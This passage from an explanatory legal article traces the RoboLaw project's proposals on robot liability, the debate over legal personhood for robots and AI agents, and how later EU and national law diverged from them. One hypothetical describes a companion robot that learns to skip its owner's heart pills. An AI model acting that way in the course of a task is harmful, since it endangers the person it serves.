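The signatories' objection to the company model assumed a robot that stood alone. Bertolini's robot has people to supply its capital, to own it and collect a dividend, and to authorise its transactions, and the objection does not show that such a robot could not be a company of some kind. But a company also has directors who can settle a claim or defend a lawsuit. Bertolini did not say who would do this for a companion robot, and the RoboLaw survey had left open who would represent a robot in court. If the owner would, a reader may wonder why the victim should not simply sue the owner. The same reply can be made to the objection to the trust model, and it leaves the same doubt.

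The RENFORCE article, whose author signed the letter after a seminar at Utrecht University, raised two further difficulties. The Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions independently of external control or influence, but every robot has a builder, and even the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, could be described as taking decisions by following its rules. RoboLaw mostly avoids this problem because its proposal depended on a robot's job, not its degree of autonomy. The article also reported that Sybe de Vries, a speaker at the seminar, questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality. A new type of legal person for companion robots, as in RoboLaw, would raise the same question.

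### Robots as a liability shield

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant agreed with Bertolini that legal personhood is a fiction lawmakers can extend to a machine. But they argued that doing so would be a mistake, because people could use the machine to avoid paying for harm they had caused, and the machine itself would be hard to hold to account.

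One of their precedents was the International Tin Council, which several governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, leaving very large debts. Because the council was a separate legal person, the English courts did not let its creditors recover the money from those governments.

Bryson and her co-authors were responding to the general idea of legal status for robots, which the EU was then considering. But their argument also applies to RoboLaw, because Bertolini openly wanted to shield the humans behind the robot. He thought this was acceptable if the robot had "sufficient economic resources", so the size of its fund matters a great deal.

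If a companion robot with €30,000 dropped a woman while lifting her out of bed, and her broken hip required €200,000 of care, she would bear the other €170,000 unless she could also sue the owner or the manufacturer. Lawmakers could require every robot to hold €200,000, but then a family or a care home would have to set aside that much for a machine that will probably never injure anyone. Insurance covers rare, expensive accidents more cheaply because thousands of owners share the risk. If the law made the robot buy insurance, the insurance would pay most of the compensation, and the owner could have bought it instead. Bertolini had admitted that insurance could achieve some of the same results as personhood, but he did not explain when personhood would do better.

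The 2017 resolution contains a similar tension. In paragraph 52, the Parliament opposed limiting a victim's damages merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. An electronic person with a small fund would formally satisfy this rule but would still leave the victim short of money.

### Separate funds without full personhood

Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, thought both sides were confusing legal agency with legal personhood, which he distinguished in *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018). A machine has legal agency if the law gives effect to what it does, for instance when it concludes a contract for someone. Full personhood would give it rights and duties in general. He wanted lawmakers to consider new forms of agency and accountability in contract and business law, but to reject full personhood for the foreseeable future.

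His earlier work used an analogy from Roman law. Enslaved people were not legal persons, but a master could let them trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and the master was often liable for their deals only up to the fund's value. A robot could have a similar fund. This would provide much of what Bertolini wanted without the word "person", which had caused most of the alarm. It would not answer the objection from Bryson and her co-authors, because the victim of a robot with a small fund is no better off if the robot is called an agent instead of a person.

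Bertolini defended the Parliament soon after it voted. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), he called personhood a "possible non-issue". He saw no technical, philosophical or legal basis for claiming that robots are persons by nature, but thought personhood might in some cases be open for discussion as a practical tool, like corporate personhood. He read the resolution as proposing only this practical tool, to help register, insure and manage certain devices, "in particular nonembodied AI".

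This reading was generous to the Parliament. Paragraph 59(f) concerns compensation, but in the recitals the Parliament also asked about the nature of robots, the kind of question Bertolini wanted lawmakers to avoid. His emphasis on AI without a body also fits the resolution poorly, since the Parliament listed "at least a minor physical support" among the characteristics of a smart robot. His example had also changed, from care robots in 2014 to software in 2017. Software is arguably the better candidate, because a separate account is more useful for a program that trades all day than for a robot that helps someone out of bed.

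Palmerini returned to the subject in a 2020 Italian article on legal subjectivity and artificial agents. In its title, she asks whether legal subjectivity for such agents is "una soluzione in cerca di un problema", a solution in search of a problem.

### The EU's rejection and the debate since

The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic personality, which was absent from the AI strategy it published on 25 April 2018. In November 2019 an expert group it had appointed to study liability for new technologies advised against the idea, arguing that existing persons or organisations can and should answer for the harm that autonomous systems cause.

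The experts' reasons apply to RoboLaw's version as well as the Parliament's. A claim against an electronic person would be worthless unless that person had its own funds, so the new status would in effect cap liability at the amount of those funds. Victims would try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with companies, so lawsuits about who was responsible would continue.

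The Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI. It reasoned that harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them, so it was not necessary to give the systems legal personality. In a second resolution that day, on intellectual property, it also rejected legal personality for AI, partly because of the effect on human creators. The EU has since regulated the companies and people who make and use AI, without creating electronic persons.

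Scholars still debate the question, mainly because of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately to solve particular problems. For example, an AI that makes contracts might need enough legal identity for others to impose sanctions on it. This argument resembles Bertolini's functional one, but it concerns software and does not assume that the company is the right model.

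In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose legal duties instead of a fund. The law would impose these duties directly on AI agents, and developers would design agents to refuse illegal instructions. The RoboLaw survey had doubted that programmers could build vague legal rules into a machine's code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the rules into code. This reply weakens one of RoboLaw's practical doubts about robots as parties to contracts, but an agent that understands its duties still needs money, whether its own or someone else's, to compensate a person it has injured.

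## Which recommendations later law adopted

No later law adopts any of RoboLaw's main recommendations in full. The recommendation on insurance for driverless cars came closest to being adopted, but only in national law. The EU did nearly the opposite of what RoboLaw recommended on producers' liability, which takes up most of Bertolini's chapters. "Reversed" in the table means the law moved away from what the team wanted.

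| Recommendation | Later law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for victims of driverless cars, on the same terms across the EU | British and German law; no common EU rule on who is liable | Partly adopted |
| Black boxes in companion robots | Logging duties in the AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Partly adopted |
| Surgical robot's record open to patients on request | Court-ordered disclosure under the 2024 directive | Partly adopted |
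| European certificate for robotic surgeons | None | Not adopted |
| Narrow, binding standards for each class of device | Machinery Regulation, AI Act | Partly adopted |
| Less liability for makers of certified devices | 2024 Product Liability Directive | Reversed |
| No-fault fund for prostheses | None | Not adopted |
| Legal personality for some companion robots | None | Not adopted |

The best-documented link between RoboLaw and later law is indirect. RoboLaw inspired Delvaux's report for the Parliament, and Mahler, in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats the Machinery Regulation as part of the Commission's response to the resolution that followed. This is decent evidence that RoboLaw helped get robots onto the EU's agenda, but it doesn't show that any particular rule came from the guidelines, and a match between a recommendation and a later law doesn't prove influence either.

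### Insurance for driverless vehicles

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 closely resembles the first of Bertolini's two insurance models. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 requires the insurer to pay, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The person in the driver's seat can claim too. Under section 5, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was responsible, possibly the manufacturer.

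Bertolini had wanted lawmakers to consider exempting the makers of certified vehicles from insurers' claims. A second British law, from 2024, sets up an authorisation procedure for self-driving cars, but authorisation does not exempt the manufacturer from these claims.

Germany needed less new law because section 7 of its Road Traffic Act already made a car's keeper liable for injuries from the car's operation, even without fault, and keepers must carry insurance. The rule is much older than RoboLaw and applies whether a person or a computer is driving. In 2017 parliament doubled the limit on this liability for deaths and injuries to €10m when an automated system is driving. In 2021 it allowed driverless cars in approved areas, under a human supervisor whom the keeper's insurance must also cover.

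The German experience favours the view that courts could have worked out liability for driverless cars case by case under existing law. Bertolini considered and rejected this view in the companion paper, published in the collection by Heusel and colleagues, arguing that Europe should encourage the technology. German keeper liability does relieve the victim of having to sue the carmaker.

The EU requires motor insurance in every member state, but national law still largely decides who is liable for a crash. The common European terms that the Tilburg group wanted do not exist.

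### Black boxes and surgical records

RoboLaw recommended black boxes for companion robots, but the EU first required them in cars. Under the General Safety Regulation of 2019, new car models have needed an event data recorder since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024. The recorder stores data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The data are anonymous, and authorities can obtain them only for accident research and analysis, so they are of little use to a victim trying to prove a claim. German law is more helpful to victims because it requires cars with automated driving to store when and where control passed between driver and system, and lets victims obtain this record if they need it for a claim.

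Two newer laws could apply to companion robots. Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but many companion robots will not count as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is closer to what the team had in mind. Makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must enable the recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. However, the purpose is to let regulators check compliance. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* also notes that the regulation excludes certain household appliances, so some home robots may not be covered.

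Victims benefit from these duties indirectly, through the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaced the 1985 product liability rules. Under the directive, a court should presume that a product was defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires.

Later law has done less to give patients a right to a surgical robot's record. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate, but the user of a surgical robot is normally the hospital. Under the 2024 directive, a patient can ask a court to order disclosure after presenting enough evidence to make a claim plausible. RoboLaw recommended that patients get the record "upon simple request", before they had decided whether to sue.

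### A certificate for robotic surgeons

The EU has no certificate for surgeons who operate with robots. Its rules on professional qualifications set minimum training for doctors and cover many specialties, but not the use of particular machines. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to state in their instructions any special training that users need, but a surgeon who operates without that training does not break this rule.

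Part of the difficulty is that the EU has limited power over health care. In the companion paper, Palmerini cited Article 168 of the EU treaty as a basis for European action on health, but the same article leaves the organisation and delivery of health services to member states. RoboLaw also relied on the free movement of professionals. This gives the EU more room to act, but a licence to use one kind of machine in an operating theatre would still intrude on national health systems.

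Manufacturers had a reason to improve training even without an EU law. Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci robot, faced many American lawsuits alleging that it trained surgeons badly. The company and the US Department of Defense then chose ten institutions to develop a common programme, according to the companion paper in Heusel and colleagues. Such a programme can become a professional norm, but hospitals can ignore it.

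### Technical standards and the AI Act

Bertolini complained in 2014 that the Machinery Directive was far too broad, because it covered any assembly of linked parts "at least one of which moves". The 2023 regulation that replaces it keeps those words but adds requirements for autonomous and self-learning machines. It also requires independent bodies to assess machines whose safety functions use machine learning. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

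The regulation sets general safety requirements and leaves the details to standards bodies, which had already produced over a thousand standards under the old directive, according to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. Manufacturers who follow these standards are presumed to comply, but they may choose another solution, whereas Bertolini wanted the standards to be binding. The regulation does rely on expert bodies to write detailed safety rules, as he recommended, but the EU had worked that way since the 1980s, so the idea did not originate with RoboLaw.

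The AI Act uses the same technique for a much broader subject. Standards bodies are writing rules on matters such as risk management and data quality for high-risk AI in general, whereas Bertolini had wanted separate standards for products such as upper-limb prostheses. The work ran late, which is awkward for RoboLaw because Bertolini had recommended standards bodies partly for their speed. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for proposing to delay the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed parts of the Act, as Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026) reports.

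The AI Act is also a good test of the device-by-device method, because it is one general law for AI in every industry. The Act bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, and asks little of most others. As adopted, it treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The second is when people use the AI for a listed purpose such as hiring or credit scoring. The core duties are much the same for a medical device and for recruitment software.

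Much of EU law still sets separate rules for different devices. A prosthesis, for example, still has to meet the Medical Device Regulation. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because the EU intends to write similar requirements into vehicle law. Mahler describes the EU's overall response to the Parliament's 2017 request as piecemeal. That response is therefore closer to RoboLaw's advice than to the single framework the Parliament had in mind.

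The Act sorts systems by what they might do to people, which also fits RoboLaw's functional perspective. But it applies only to systems that meet a technical definition of AI, the kind of threshold Bertolini thought lawmakers should avoid. A surgical robot that merely copies the surgeon's hand movements may fall outside the definition, although it can injure a patient as badly as one with AI.

General-purpose AI is an awkward case for RoboLaw's method, and it caused trouble for the EU's approach as well. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems mainly by intended purpose and had no separate rules for models with no fixed purpose. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules that apply to the model itself, whatever product it ends up in. Since August 2025, firms that supply these models have had to document them and give information to companies building on them. Suppliers of the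 most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks.

### The 2024 directive and producers' liability

For cars, prostheses and surgical robots, Bertolini wanted lawmakers to consider protecting producers from lawsuits once their devices had passed strict safety tests. Article 15 of the 2024 directive rules this out by preventing contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding a producer's liability to the injured person. The preamble gives financial ceilings as an example of such a limit. In 2014 Bertolini could still cite Article 16 of the old directive, which let a country cap a producer's total liability for identical items with the same defect, but the new directive has no equivalent.

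Breaking a safety standard now harms a producer's case more than meeting one helps it. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Meeting every requirement counts in the producer's favour, but it removes liability only if complying with the law caused the defect.

The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the producer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The producer can rebut each presumption.

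The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. This partly fills the gap RoboLaw left for "softbots". If a firm's AI model is a defective component of another company's robot, the victim can sue both companies, and the same liability rules apply whether the model is in a care robot or a car. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so someone whose software agent lost money on a trade could not recover it under these rules. Free open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt.

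Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The man whose companion robot learned to skip his heart pills would have a much better case. The manufacturer could no longer escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after sale if the fault lay in software it still controlled, and the ability to send updates counts as control.

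The development-risk defence remains in a narrower form. Article 11 now refers to the state of knowledge when the product was marketed or while it was under the manufacturer's control. A producer might read the "or" as a choice, but the preamble suggests that a producer who keeps updating a robot must keep up with new knowledge about its defects. Countries that had abolished the defence may keep their rules, and others may abolish it for specific types of product if they can justify doing so. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will mostly keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

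The RoboLaw team had worried that makers of companion robots would escape liability, and this is roughly what it wanted for those robots. The reversal concerns the other three devices.

Bertolini feared a chilling effect on new technology, while the EU, in the directive's preamble, expects clearer rules and equal protection for victims "irrespective of the technology involved" to encourage people to take up new products, including AI. Neither side had much direct evidence. By December 2030 the Commission must review the directive's costs and benefits and check whether producers can still get liability insurance. That review could test Bertolini's prediction that insurance for prosthesis makers would be hard to find.

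### Start date and national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The original text applied the new rules to products marketed "after" that date and the old rules to products marketed "before" it, so neither covered products first marketed on 9 December. A correction extended the new rules to products marketed after 8 December, as Reed Smith explains. Courts will still apply the old rules to older robots for years.

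Many governments are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden's proposed law would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) pointed out that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government still had not sent a bill to parliament.

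The delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, its courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

### A robotic hand under three sets of rules

Suppose a waiter's robotic hand suddenly opens and drops a pot of coffee. The coffee scalds a customer, who faces €20,000 in treatment costs and lost wages, and ruins her €400 phone. The hand adapts to the waiter's muscle signals, and the manufacturer updated its software two months ago.

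Under the 1985 directive, she has to prove that the hand was defective, though only the manufacturer has the data. The manufacturer can argue that the hand responded correctly to a twitch in the waiter's arm, or that any defect arose after the sale. It might also use the development-risk defence. If she wins, she gets her €20,000 but nothing for the phone, because the old rules exclude the first €500 of property damage. If she loses, she could try suing the waiter, who may have done nothing wrong.

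Under RoboLaw's no-fault scheme, an injured bystander would apply to a fund and show that the accident involved a prosthesis. The fund would pay quickly, though probably less than a court would award. Bertolini's companion paper is unclear on whether she could sue the manufacturer for the rest. It expressly rules out a lawsuit by the user, and the stated aim of removing any risk of a lawsuit against the manufacturer suggests that a bystander could not sue either. She would then lose a legal right in order to encourage a device that she does not use. If she kept the right, the manufacturer would still face the unpredictable claims that the fund was supposed to remove.

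Under the 2024 directive, she has a better chance in court. The judge can order the manufacturer to disclose its data. A hand that opens by itself might count as an obvious malfunction, and if the update caused the problem, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. She can recover the full €20,000 and the price of the phone. But she may wait years for the money, and the manufacturer could still win by showing that the waiter's own muscles gave the command.

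The manufacturer would clearly prefer RoboLaw's fund. The customer's choice is harder, because the fund would pay her sooner but would pay less than the €20,000 she would probably get without it.

A country could still set up a fund for prosthesis accidents, since the directive allows compensation schemes outside liability law. But it could not take away the customer's right to sue in exchange, and that exchange made the scheme attractive to producers. The directive also mentions funds for victims who have nobody to sue or whose producer is insolvent, "preferably not funded by public revenue", whereas Bertolini had wanted the state to run or subsidise the prosthesis fund. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers, including prosthesis makers, to have enough financial cover for their potential liability.

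### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and Bertolini's 2025 study

In 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people suing over careless use or design of AI. It would have helped them obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had held a hearing on it less than two weeks earlier and was planning a final vote for February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* reports that many MEPs criticised the withdrawal.

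Bertolini's study for the same committee appeared that July. He concluded that neither the 2024 directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. He proposed making a single operator strictly liable instead. The committee only commissioned the study, though the Agence Europe headline makes his proposal sound like the Parliament's position.

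Bertolini's advice had changed a good deal since 2014, when he wanted to spare some producers from lawsuits, but his complaint about product liability had changed less. He still thought that victims should not have to prove a defect in a complicated machine, and that firms should know beforehand who would pay. If the law treated the robotic hand as high-risk AI, the scalded customer could sue a single operator without proving a defect. If that operator was the manufacturer, it would have to pay for almost any accident the hand caused, and Bertolini had warned in 2014 that such a burden might stop firms from making robotic hands at all.
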